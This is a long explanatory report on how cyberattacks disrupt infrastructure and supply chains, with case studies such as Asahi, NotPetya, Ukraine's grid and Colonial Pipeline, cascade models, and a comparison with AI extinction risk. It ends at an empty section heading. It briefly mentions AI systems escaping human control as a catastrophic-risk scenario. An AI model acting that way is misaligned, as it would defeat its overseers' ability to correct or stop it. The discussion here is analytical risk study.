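# AI-Enabled Cyberattacks on Infrastructure and Supply Chains, Compared with the Risk of Human Extinction from AI

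## How infrastructure is controlled by computers, and two ways of ranking AI risks

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would quickly harm public safety or the economy, such as electricity, water, transport, food and communications. Computers run much of the equipment in these systems and nearly all of their administration, so a cyberattack can interrupt water, power or food deliveries as well as expose data. Artificial intelligence (AI) may make such attacks cheaper to carry out. Some people who work on AI risks want governments to concentrate on immediate dangers like these, from which societies can usually recover. Others would give priority to the possibility that advanced AI leads to human extinction.

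### The computers behind a bottle of water

To put a bottle of sparkling water on a British supermarket shelf, electric pumps must bring water to a bottling plant, which needs power for its machines, plastic for the bottles and carbon dioxide for the bubbles. Some of these materials may arrive in the country by ship. One lorry then takes the bottles to a distribution centre and another takes them to the shop. *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026), by the UK's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, lists water, energy, labour, logistics, packaging and chemicals as things the entire food chain relies on. The government has even stepped in to secure supplies of carbon dioxide. Much of the food chain's traffic also passes through a few ports. About 18% by volume of the UK's imports of food, feed and drink comes in over the Short Straits, the shortest Channel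 crossings, according to the government's *United Kingdom Food Security Report 2024* (2024). For dairy and eggs the share was 42% in 2023.

Two kinds of computer are used along this route. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as orders, invoices, stock records and email. Operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical equipment.

| Stage | What office IT handles | What OT handles |
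|---|---|---|
| Water supply | Customer accounts, repair schedules | Pumps and valves |
| Electricity | Billing, trading | Generators, switches on the grid |
| Port | Customs declarations, container bookings | Cranes |
| Bottling plant | Orders, stock records, invoices | Filling, capping and labelling machines |
| Warehouse and shop | Delivery routes, restocking orders | Conveyors, refrigeration |

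Companies have connected the two kinds of system because managers want production figures on their office screens and engineers want to diagnose a distant pump without driving to it. As a result, the boundary between the systems is less clear than a table makes it look.

### What an industrial controller does

Most OT relies on industrial controllers, which are small, rugged computers that run equipment such as pumps, valves or production lines. The common type is the programmable logic controller, or PLC. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the controller's work as a loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the water level in the tank that feeds the bottling line. The controller compares the reading with a target and sends a command to an actuator, a device such as a valve or motor that acts on the process.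 The valve opens a little, the level rises, and the sensor takes a new reading, which starts the loop again. One cycle can last from milliseconds to minutes.

Once an engineer has loaded its instructions, a controller needs little human attention. Operators watch the process on a screen and change the targets as needed. In a factory, all of this happens in one place. A water company or grid operator has equipment spread across a region, so a control centre collects readings from the remote sites and sends commands back to them. Plants with dangerous processes often also have a safety system, traditionally separate from the ordinary controls, that shuts the process down when conditions become hazardous.

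OT tends to be old. NIST puts its typical life at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for office equipment, so a controller from 2012 may still have years of service left. Robert M. Lee, who heads the industrial security firm Dragos, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that OT went from mechanical to digital controls over the past 40 years, and from isolated to connected networks over the past 30. Lee's company sells protection for such systems, but NIST describes the same history.

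OT is also harder to update than office computers. An office laptop can restart overnight with new software, but a waterworks or a power station runs continuously, and an unexpected stop may spoil products, damage equipment or endanger people. The supplier and the operator therefore both test an update before anyone installs it, and the operator plans the outage days or weeks ahead. This caution is sound because human safety comes first in OT, and NIST considers a security measure unacceptable if it impairs safety. Because of these precautions, known faults can remain unfixed for much longer than they would in an office. Some OT also runs on operating systems whose makers no longer issue security fixes at all.

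### How an attack on the office stops the lorries

An attacker can stop deliveries without reaching any of this machinery. The Japanese brewer and soft-drink maker Asahi Group Holdings (2025) announced on 29 September that it had suspended order and shipment operations at its companies in Japan because of a cyberattack. Asahi then halted production at most of its 30 Japanese factories, as Claims Journal reported in *Asahi Blames Ransomware for Crippling Japanese Beer Plants* (2025). Within the week, convenience-store chains were warning customers of shortages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Japan Faces Beer Crunch After Cyberattack Hobbles Asahi’s Output* (2025).

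The cause was ransomware, malicious software that makes a victim's data unreadable until the victim pays. Asahi Group Holdings' *Investigation Results and Future Measures on Cyberattack Data Exposure* (2025) reports damage to data on servers and some PCs and does not mention harm to brewing or bottling machinery. But the company could no longer tell who had ordered what or where to send it, and a factory that cannot ship its goods will soon run out of room to store them. Staff took orders by hand, which kept some goods moving but was a poor substitute for the computer system. Manual procedures like this are one kind of buffer, as are stock and spare capacity. Just Food, a trade news site, reported that Asahi's soft-drink sales fell by around 40% in October and in November were still only about three-quarters of their level a year earlier. Computer ordering resumed in the first days of December.

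A cyber-physical attack disrupts or damages a physical process or the delivery of goods, and not only data. The attack on Asahi was one, even though it stayed within office systems. Similarly, United Natural Foods, a large grocery distributor in the United States, took its ordering and distribution systems offline after an attack in June 2025, and some shops went without key items during the weeks of delays that followed, The Record reported. Such a stoppage affects shops quickly because many keep little or no stock on site, which engineers call tight coupling. Attacks in 2025 also disrupted the British retailers Marks and Spencer and Co-op, but the National Audit Office found that food remained available overall, partly because the sector could switch to other suppliers and sell through other shops.

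### Who attacks infrastructure, and what they want

In ransomware attacks, criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment, and a business that loses sales by the hour has a strong reason to pay quickly. In an assessment published by the UK government, British cyber officials call it "almost certain" (a probability of at least 95% in their usage) that ransomware is the greatest disruptive threat to the food sector. They also think it likely that attackers see food businesses as easy to extort because production schedules are so tight. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026* treats ransomware against critical infrastructure as a continuing problem, and says the larger change is that hostile states have become bolder.

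According to the US intelligence agencies' 2025 threat assessment, quoted by MeriTalk, China could attack American infrastructure if it believed a major war with the United States was imminent. The aim would be to slow decisions in Washington, spread panic and hinder the movement of troops. A government with that purpose has reason to gain access years in advance and then do nothing visible with it. US agencies say they have found an extensive Chinese effort to do this, which they call Volt Typhoon. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations around it in the year to May 2026, and that the centre's chief executive linked about 75% of them to states. These incidents did not necessarily interrupt essential services.

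Hacktivists are politically motivated groups that want to draw attention to a cause or embarrass an opponent. They account for many of the publicly disclosed attacks on industrial systems, though SecurityWeek points out that some are state-sponsored groups in disguise. The categories overlap, and a victim may not know for months which kind of group attacked it.

Few attackers would gain from a general collapse. An extortionist needs a victim who can still pay, and a state that plans to win a war presumably wants something left afterwards. There are exceptions, such as the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to bring about the end of the world and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, 2023).

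### Uplift, catastrophe and extinction

Restraint of this kind may be a large part of why cyberattacks rarely cause infrastructure to fail. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, argued in early 2024 in the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* that capable attackers' restraint protects infrastructure more than its defences do, a situation he called a "cyberattack overhang". If that is right, the worry is that AI would give a state's abilities to people who lack a state's reasons for caution. Newman also thought that AI could in principle favour defenders if they kept their systems up to date, which many do not.

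AI's contribution to an attack is usually called uplift, meaning the increase in what an attacker can do, or in expected harm, from using AI rather than working without it. If a criminal group could break into ten companies a month with ordinary software and twelve with an AI model, its uplift is two companies a month. The increase in harm depends on who the extra victims are. It would be greater if they were a hospital and a port than if they were two firms with good backups that could reopen the next morning. A laboratory test of what a model can do therefore does not show how much damage it will add in real attacks.

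Writers on AI risk use several terms for very large harms. A global catastrophe is very large worldwide harm that humanity survives, though writers set the threshold differently. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Hendrycks and colleagues define it by the absence of any recovery, and give a permanent dystopian society as an example where people survive. Extinction risk is narrower, covering only the death of everyone. A blackout that killed millions and wrecked the world economy for a decade would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one unless it somehow made recovery impossible.

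### Two ways of ranking the risks

One way of ranking risks focuses on harm that is probable, near-term and recoverable. In its simplest form, an analyst multiplies the chance of an event by the damage it would do, so a 10% yearly chance of a £1 billion loss ranks equally with a 1% chance of a £10 billion loss. Britain's National Risk Register, which covers the most significant risks over the next two years, similarly rates risks by likelihood and impact. It lists a national power outage as unlikely but catastrophic, the highest category of impact. Officials must still judge how to respond to such a rating. After a 2023 exercise recommended detailed national plans for a power outage, the department responsible for food decided that a full emergency plan would cost too much for the level of risk and likelihood, and it is writing a more basic one. The National Audit Office criticised the department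 for deciding this without first stating how much risk it was prepared to accept. Cyberattacks on companies rank high under this approach because they happen every year and insurers and accountants can estimate the losses.

The other way is to rank risks by whether humanity could lose everything. A person who does this gives special weight to irreversible outcomes, even when their probability is low or very hard to estimate, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Power cuts and empty shelves then matter mainly if they could lead to an irreversible disaster or make one more likely. Most of the attention goes to other possible causes. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss at length AI-assisted pandemics and AI systems that escape human control, while cyberwarfare appears in their summary mainly as part of a military race in which events might move too fast for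 the people in charge to control.

This second outlook had been a specialist concern, but it became widely known on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. It called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta. The statement was deliberately short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, according to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). In *Statement on AI Extinction*, posted on the forum LessWrong,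 the organisers wrote that they hoped to bring the subject into mainstream discussion.

This short sentence contains no probability, no date, no account of how extinction would happen and no call to neglect smaller harms. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the same press release that society should also deal with the damage AI was already doing. Supporters of the two rankings can agree on all of this and still disagree about where additional money and skilled engineers should go.

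For infrastructure, that disagreement depends on three questions. The first is how far a disruption spreads. Losing one brand of soft drink for a month is far less harmful than losing electricity across a continent for the same time, and only disruptions at the most severe end of this range are relevant to human survival. The second is whether AI makes disruption easier to cause, and if so for which attackers. The third is how governments and companies, given those answers, should divide their money and attention between keeping essential services running and preventing human extinction.

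## Why a local failure can spread through a supply network

Small failures happen in supply networks every day. A pump breaks or a lorry arrives late, and the next firm in line draws on its stock until supply resumes. In a cascading failure, however, one failure causes others in connected systems. Sociologists, physicists and economists have each studied when this happens. Much of their work concerns accidents and natural disasters, but it is also relevant to attacks, because a bottling plant without electricity stops whether a storm or a criminal cut the supply.

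### Complexity and tight coupling

The best-known account of how local failures spread is Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow, a sociologist, had written a paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, in which more than half of the reactor core melted. Four things went wrong, three of which had happened before, and the operators could easily have dealt with any one of the four alone. Together they produced misleading readings, and the operators made the situation worse by following their training.

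Perrow traced such accidents to two properties of a system. One is complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow at the time. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia entry on the theory, contrasts an assembly line with a chemical plant. A fault in the middle of the assembly line will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end. The chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so trouble in one place can appear somewhere that seems unrelated.

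The other property is what Perrow calls tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system, stocks are low, steps cannot be delayed or reordered, there is only one way to do the job, and there is little spare equipment or staff. The only buffers and substitutes are those the designers built in. People in a loosely coupled system can improvise. A university, for example, is complex but loosely coupled, so it can replace an absent teacher or postpone a course. A dam is simple but tightly coupled, and if it breaks, nobody can stop the failure even though everyone understands what is happening.

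A system with both properties can fail in ways its staff cannot understand in time to contain the failure. Perrow called this a "normal" accident because it comes from the system's design, even if it is very rare. Extra alarms and backups may not prevent it, since they add parts that can interact. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) excludes the nuclear disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima from this definition because they were failures of management and therefore avoidable.

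The theory needs some adjustment for cyberattacks. Normal accidents are rare because several failures must coincide by chance, but an attacker can cause more than one on purpose. However, an intruder who does not understand a complex system may be no better than its operators at predicting how it will respond.

### The objection from high-reliability researchers

Other researchers, notably Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, thought this too pessimistic. They studied organisations that did dangerous work for years with very few accidents, such as American air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They attributed this record to good organisation, with skilled staff who constantly look for small faults, learn from them, and can depart from the rules when they know the equipment better than the rule-makers did. If they are right, a well-run grid or port can be safe even if it is complex and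 tightly coupled.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, found that both schools of thought misjudged which systems are complex and tightly coupled. Perrow classified whole industries by complexity and coupling, but the categories did not match their accident records. He put commercial aircraft in the dangerous category, though they rarely crash, and manufacturing in the safe one, though oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. The safety of air traffic control does not refute Perrow, however, because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors with limited handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct an error.

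This seems to me the most useful result of the debate for infrastructure, because it means engineers can choose how tightly to couple a system. Loose coupling is often less efficient, so they do not always choose it. Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that backups can give false confidence. The managers who launched the space shuttle Challenger relied partly on a second seal behind the first, but the failure of one caused the other to fail. Two backup servers with the same software fault have a similar weakness.

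Perrow later became less pessimistic about failures spreading from one system to another. Around 1 January 2000, many computers risked misreading the new year, and some people feared a worldwide chain of breakdowns. Cash machines, power plants and traffic lights did fail in places, but the failures remained isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. A single plant may be tightly coupled inside but only loosely connected to everything around it. However, this was an easier test than a surprise attack would be, because everyone knew the date in advance, companies had spent years on repairs, and staff were watching for trouble.

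### When two networks need each other

Perrow's theory gives no way to calculate how far a failure will spread. Physicists have tried to do so by modelling systems as networks, in which each component is a node and lines join the nodes that are connected. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models two networks that keep each other running. Its example is a power grid and the communications network that controls it. Every computer needs electricity from a power station, and every station needs instructions from a computer. These needs are called dependencies, and when a node fails, the node that depends on it fails too.

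In the model, a node must also belong to the main connected group in its own network to keep working. Nodes separated from that group stop working, even if they are undamaged.

In an invented example, six power stations are connected in a row, in the order 1-2-3-4-5-6. Each station has a computer with the same number, and the station and computer depend on each other. The computers are also connected in a row, but in the order 1-3-4-5-6-2. Then station 5 breaks down.

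| Step | What stops | Stations still working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Station 5 breaks down | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| 2 | Station 6 is cut off from the main group | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | Computers 5 and 6 have no power | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | Computer 2 is cut off from the main group | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 5 | Station 2 has no computer to control it | 1, 3, 4 |
| 6 | Station 1 is cut off, and computer 1 loses power | 3, 4 |

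The breakdown disabled four stations, but would have disabled only two if the stations could have run without computers. Because the networks depended on each other, the damage passed back and forth between them, each time reaching nodes that had looked safe a step earlier.

Buldyrev and colleagues worked out the result for very large networks with random connections. Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure. Let *g*<sub>A</sub>(*y*) be the share of network A's remaining nodes that stay in its main group when a share *y* remains, and define *g*<sub>B</sub> in the same way for network B. The cascade comes to rest where both of these equations hold:

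*x* = *p* · *g*<sub>A</sub>(*y*)  and  *y* = *p* · *g*<sub>B</sub>(*x*)

Here *x* is the share of nodes still available to B after the failures in A, and *y* is the share still available to A after the failures in B. The equations always have a solution where both are zero, which means total collapse. When *p* is large enough, they also have a solution well above zero, where the cascade stops with much of the system still working. As *p* falls, this second solution decreases slightly and then disappears, leaving no level above zero where the cascade can stop. At that point, one more small loss takes the system from a large working group to none. In a single network with random connections, the main group instead shrinks smoothly to nothing.

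Near the tipping point, the outcome depends partly on chance. In the paper's simulations, which used 128,000 nodes and identical settings, some runs kept a main group and others broke up completely. The paper's calculation also shows a long pause before the collapse, when few nodes fail and the worst could seem to be over.

A single network survives random failures better if it has some hubs, meaning nodes with very many connections. But when two networks depend on each other, hubs make them more vulnerable to random failures, because a well-connected power station may depend on a poorly connected computer.

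The model assumes harsher conditions than a real grid faces. Every node depends completely on a partner, with no battery, diesel generator or manual controls to fall back on, and no one makes repairs. A follow-up, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), also covers partial dependence, which is closer to a real grid, where some equipment can run for a time without instructions from elsewhere.

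### What a network map leaves out

A more basic objection is that many network models misrepresent how electricity flows. In these models, when a component fails, its load moves to its nearest neighbours. Real current divides among all the available paths, so the extra load may appear on a distant line while a neighbour carries less than before.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much this matters. They simulated component failures in 40 areas of the grid in eastern North America and in a standard test network. For each simulation, they measured how badly the failures broke up the map by calculating how many generators each point could still reach. They then calculated the size of the blackout with a second model that approximated the physics and disconnected overloaded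 lines.

The correlation between damage to the map and blackout size was 0.477 over all simulations for the 40 areas. Squaring that gives about 0.23, so damage to the map accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in blackout size. The maps got some general trends right when the team averaged many simulations, but they predicted single events poorly. They sometimes understated the danger, since some failures that hardly changed the map led to very large blackouts. The blackout sizes are also estimates, because Hines and colleagues used a simplified model of the grid.

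*Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models* (2013) explains that researchers still use maps because these require very little data, while the most accurate physical models take too much computing to run for a large grid and many possible failures.

Models need a realistic pattern of initial damage, but many studies remove nodes at random. Rachunok and Nateghi (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Electric Power Infrastructure Resilience to the Spatial Distribution*, simulated hurricane damage to the grid of a county on the US Gulf Coast. They disabled 60% of its nodes each time, in line with the actual damage from Hurricane Katrina, but varied which nodes failed. On average, about 40% of customers kept their power under every pattern. The figure ranged from 34% to 48% over 100 runs when the damage was scattered at random, and from 27% to 54% when it was clustered. Assuming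 random damage therefore made the forecast look more certain than it was. Cyber damage may cluster differently, among sites that share equipment or software and may be far apart.

Maps also omit what people do after a failure. The attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed much of the internet equipment in lower Manhattan, including the ends of transatlantic cables. But worldwide traffic was flowing normally within a few hours because the network could redirect data to spare routes, according to *Modeling social resilience* (Schweitzer, Andres and colleagues, 2023). When much of Italy lost electricity in 2003, the failure spread at once to transport, stranding 30,000 train passengers and grounding every flight in the country, according to *Network Resilience* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020). Electricity began returning to most places after several hours, and daily life went back to normal.

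For these reasons, I would treat the paired-network model as an explanation of how an abrupt collapse could happen. It does not estimate how likely one is. Schweitzer and colleagues similarly distinguish models that explain why cascades occur from statistics on how often large ones occur.

### How stock delays a shortage

Failures spread quickly through a power grid partly because it stores little electricity compared with what it delivers. Firms can store most goods, and their stock can shorten a stoppage or absorb it completely. Suppose a carbon dioxide supplier stops for seven days. A bottling plant with enough gas for three days then stops for four, and the supermarket depot it supplies, with enough bottles for two days, runs out for only two.

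The plant runs normally for three days and then stops for four. The depot receives no bottles for those four days, covers two of them from stock, and has nothing to send to shops for the other two. Each stage loses as many days as the previous stage's stoppage lasts, minus the days of stock it holds, or none if the stock lasts longer.

| | Stock | Days lost | Stock if doubled | Days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
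| Carbon dioxide supplier | n/a | 7 | n/a | 7 |
| Bottling plant | 3 days | 4 | 6 days | 1 |
| Supermarket depot | 2 days | 2 | 4 days | 0 |

In the original case, the two stocks total five days. A stoppage of up to five days doesn't interrupt deliveries to the shops, but they lose a full day of deliveries for each day beyond that. The harm to shoppers can therefore rise quickly after days when they notice nothing. Doubling the stock prevents the shortage here, but the extra storage costs money, and it may not be possible to double the stock of fresh food.

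The calculation leaves out a good deal. If the bottler can buy gas elsewhere from the fourth day, it loses no days at all. Other omissions make the result too optimistic:

- **Shared suppliers.** If the depot uses the same ordering software as the gas supplier, and that software is what failed, the depot stops on the first day however many bottles it has.
- **Panic buying.** If shoppers hear of the problem and buy twice as much, the depot's two days of stock last one day, and it loses three days instead of two.
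- **Restart time.** If the plant needs two days to clean and test its machines after the gas arrives, it loses six days and the depot loses four.

Stock is also of little use if a firm cannot process the orders for it, as happened at Asahi.

### Why most shocks average out

A modern economy has a vast number of such chains, and some firm is always in trouble, but this usually has little effect on total output. If 100 firms of equal size each have output that varies by about 10% a year for unrelated reasons, good years at some tend to offset bad years at others, and their combined output varies by only about 1%. With 10,000 firms, it would vary by about 0.1%.

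This reasoning fails if the firms' troubles are connected. *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) works out mathematically when that happens in an economy whose industries buy from one another. A problem in one industry reduces what its customers can make, which affects their customers in turn. These shocks still largely cancel out if the industries are of similar importance as suppliers, but if a few supply a large part of the economy, a problem in one of them can reduce output across the whole economy.

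Finding these industries requires counting indirect customers as well as direct ones. A firm that sells a chemical to just three companies may seem unimportant, even if those three supply hundreds of others. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that an economy is not more volatile merely because each industry has few suppliers.

*The Network Origins of Large Economic Downturns*, a later paper by three of the same economists, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, shows that links between industries can raise the chance of a deep recession from almost nothing to a substantial level, even when no industry suffers an extreme shock. Both papers are about swings in the output of a whole economy, and neither can be used to predict whether a particular town will run short of food on a given day.

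### What the 2011 earthquake did to distant firms

The March 2011 earthquake in Japan, which was followed by a tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident, let economists measure how a local failure spreads from firm to firm. The disaster was severe, it hit one region, and no firm's business decisions had caused it. If distant firms with trading partners in the disaster area then lost more sales than other distant firms, supply links were the likely reason.

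*Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2021) found this pattern. The disruption spread to the customers of firms hit by the disaster, which lacked parts and materials, and to their suppliers, which lost orders. It also reached firms with no direct connection to the area. In an early version of the study, customers of firms that had gone out of business there lost sales, and so did firms two and three links further along. Firms with partners in the disaster area also tended to form new trading relationships, a kind of substitution missing from the stock example.

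Carvalho and colleagues put these findings into a model of the Japanese economy and estimated that the earthquake and its aftermath reduced the growth of Japan's real gross domestic product (GDP), its total output adjusted for inflation, by 0.47 percentage points. Carvalho writes in *From Micro to Macro via Production Networks* that the effects would have stayed largely within the affected areas if supply chains had not broken.

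That is a large sum for a country of Japan's size, but it is far from economic collapse, even though the disaster was one of the worst that a rich country has suffered in decades. I think this is some of the best evidence that a shock can spread widely through supply networks and still be contained. It is a limited guide to cyberattacks, because most of Japan was undamaged and could help with recovery, while malicious software can strike many regions at the same time. Annual GDP is also a poor measure of a short emergency, since a week without water could kill people and barely change it.

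### A few ports, software vendors and component makers

The economic theory suggests that concentration deserves particular attention because it prevents shocks from averaging out. For ports, the effect of a closure depends mainly on spare capacity. If four equal ports each run at 60% of capacity and one closes, the others can take its traffic and run at 80%. If all four run at 90% and one closes, a sixth of the total traffic has no port to use. Some of that cargo could wait, but fresh food could not wait long.

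When a factory that makes specialised components shuts down, its output can be slow to replace. Customers may have designed their products around one part, and a rival may need months to build and test a replacement. Having a few weeks of stock does little unless the factory reopens soon.

Companies can depend on the same software vendor in ways that ordinary supply maps can miss. A water company, a shipping line and a bakery may all run the same program even if they never do business with one another. A fault in that program, or a malicious update to it, can reach all of them at once, as happened to companies in many countries in the NotPetya attack of 2017. Being far apart does not protect them, and a second supplier is little help if it uses the same program.

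Perrow wanted to reduce such concentrations as well as defend them. Perrow's later book *The Next Catastrophe* argues for making targets smaller, so that a failure or an attack does less damage and terrorists have less to gain. In a talk on the book, Perrow applied the idea to electricity, computer systems, chemicals and food. This resembles the loose coupling that Leveson and colleagues found in air traffic control, where separate parts can fail without bringing down the rest.

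Breaking up a large supplier has drawbacks, however. Large ports and factories are often cheaper to run, and a large software vendor can afford a security team that a small one cannot. Ten small vendors with weak defences might suffer more attacks in total than one strong vendor, though each attack would affect fewer customers. A government might reasonably prefer the strong vendor if it worries mainly about frequent losses, or the ten small ones if it worries mainly about a nationwide stoppage.

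## What past cyberattacks and outages did to supplies

In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malicious software intended to cripple Ukrainian organisations. It also disabled computers at a Danish shipping line, an American drug maker, a parcel carrier and a British advertising group, which had little in common except offices in Ukraine. The attack is one of the best-documented cases of damage spreading to unrelated firms through a shared program. AI played no known part in it, or in the power cuts, fuel shortages and factory closures that make up most of the record of past cyberattacks and outages.

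### NotPetya, 2017

NotPetya looked like ransomware, but paying could not recover the data because the attackers had kept no way to unlock it. Ukraine suffered most, but the software also spread from Ukrainian subsidiaries to their parent companies' networks around the world. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, identified eight large listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya had disrupted. Together, these companies reported losses of $1.8 billion.

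The drug maker Merck lost the most, about $670 million, and for a time could not fill orders for some vaccines. FedEx lost $400 million after the attack crippled its European subsidiary TNT Express. Six weeks later, TNT's customers still faced delays and its staff were doing some work by hand. The food company Mondelez lost $180 million. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because it had never fully connected its computer systems. This is the kind of loose coupling Perrow recommended, though WPP may not have intended it as protection.

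The $1.8 billion leaves out Ukrainian organisations, hospitals and private firms. A more widely quoted figure for the total damage is $10 billion, from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to *Wired*.

### How Maersk recovered

A.P. Møller-Maersk, then the world's largest container shipping line, had to rebuild almost its whole computer network, reinstalling 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications over ten days. At its terminals in the Port of New York and New Jersey, the computers, phones and gates stopped working and staff switched to paper documents. Crosignani and colleagues report that Maersk's volume fell by only 20% because staff handled the other 80% manually. Maersk put its loss at about $300 million, including missed revenue and repair costs.

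The recovery also needed some luck. NotPetya had destroyed nearly every copy of the records that Maersk's network used to recognise its users and machines. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the office there before the attack, according to Andy Greenberg's reporting for *Wired*. In a teaching case on Maersk, Columbia University's school of international affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2022) stresses two precautions that depend less on luck: dividing a company's network into separate sections and planning in advance how to recover its data.

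### What the customers lost

A firm that relied on Maersk or Merck could lose money even if none of its own computers were infected. Crosignani and colleagues, economists in the US Federal Reserve system, tried to measure these losses. They used a database of almost a million trading relationships to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies. They then compared company accounts from 2014 to 2018 for a sample of 15,781 firms.

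The economists used a method called difference-in-differences, because profits rise and fall for many reasons and a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. They illustrate it with two American makers of medical equipment of similar size. One ships its goods with Maersk, which has a Ukrainian subsidiary, and the other with Evergreen Marine, which escaped the attack. Suppose that the first firm's yearly profit falls from 6.0% of its assets to 5.0%, while the second's rises from 6.0% to 6.3%. The estimated effect of the attack is then a loss of 1.3 percentage points, because the first firm lost 1.0 point and would presumably have gained 0.3 without the attack.

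For the whole sample, the comparison takes this form:

*Y*<sub>ijt</sub> = *α* + *β* · *Post*<sub>t</sub> · *Affected*<sub>i</sub> + *ξ*<sub>i</sub> + *η*<sub>jt</sub> + *ε*<sub>ijt</sub>

Here *Y* is firm *i*'s profit before interest and tax in year *t*, divided by its assets. *Post* is one in 2017 and 2018 and zero in earlier years. *Affected* is one for customers of the eight companies and zero for other firms. The term *ξ* removes permanent differences between firms, and *η* removes yearly changes shared by all firms of the same industry, country and size (the group *j*). *α* is a constant and *ε* is the remaining variation. The key number is *β*, the change in profit that only the affected customers experienced.

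The design is persuasive because a customer's own security was unrelated to whether its shipping line had a Ukrainian office, and because profits in the two groups had followed similar paths before 2017.

The estimate of *β* was a loss of 1.3 percentage points, about a quarter of a typical firm's profit rate. Crosignani and colleagues converted this into $7.3 billion of lost profit, four times what the eight companies themselves lost. The standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, was 0.6 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.1 to 2.5 points. If the dollar figure varies in proportion, it could be anywhere from under $1 billion to about $14 billion, so the evidence that customers lost money is stronger than the evidence for the exact multiple.

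Customers with only one to four suppliers in the disrupted industry lost 2.9 points, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. Losses were also larger when the supplier made specialised products. Alternative suppliers therefore seem to have limited the losses.

The disruption did not spread as far as the one after Japan's 2011 earthquake, which reached firms two and three links away. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant loss among the eight companies' suppliers or among the customers of their direct customers. The direct customers spent their cash reserves and borrowed from banks at higher interest rates. Compared with similar firms, they did not cut jobs or investment, and they were more likely to find new suppliers afterwards. They also tended to drop the suppliers that had failed them. The economy was growing and credit was easy to get at the time. In a recession,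 more of them might have passed the damage on.

### The power cuts in Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

NotPetya stopped deliveries mainly by disabling office computers, while two earlier attacks in Ukraine interrupted the electricity supply itself. On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power at three regional distribution companies. The cuts lasted up to six hours and, according to US investigators, affected about 225,000 customers. Almost a year later, an attack on a substation cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over all three attacks.

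The power came back quickly because Ukrainian engineers could still run the grid by hand. In 2015 crews drove to the substations and operated the switches themselves, and the power companies worked with less automation for some time afterwards. A utility without manual controls, or without staff who could use them, would be closer to the paired-network model of Buldyrev and colleagues.

Public accounts of these attacks report how many customers lost service and for how many hours, but they include no standard estimate of the cost. A few hours without heating in December is unpleasant and may endanger some people, but it has little effect on economic statistics.

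### A fuel pipeline and four ports

Colonial Pipeline carries close to half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021, the company found ransomware in its office systems and shut down the pipeline as a precaution. The company began restarting it on 12 May. In those five days, drivers in the south-eastern states rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of filling stations ran dry. Some stayed empty after the restart because fuel moves through the pipeline at little more than walking pace.

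Panic buying probably made the shortage much worse. Other supply routes eased it, and the federal government relaxed limits on drivers' working hours so that lorries could carry more fuel. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the US Justice Department later recovered about half. The ransom is a poor measure of the damage because it leaves out what drivers, airlines and filling stations lost.

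In November 2023, the port operator DP World Australia, which handles about 40% of the country's container trade, detected an intruder and disconnected its network from the internet. Ships could still unload at its terminals in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Fremantle, but lorries could not collect the containers. The terminals reopened after three days with about 30,000 containers waiting, and the company needed another week to clear them. It published no figure for the cost to its customers.

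In both cases the operator itself stopped the service to contain an intrusion. This was probably sensible, since neither company could have known much at the time about how far the intruder had got.

### Jaguar Land Rover and United Natural Foods, 2025

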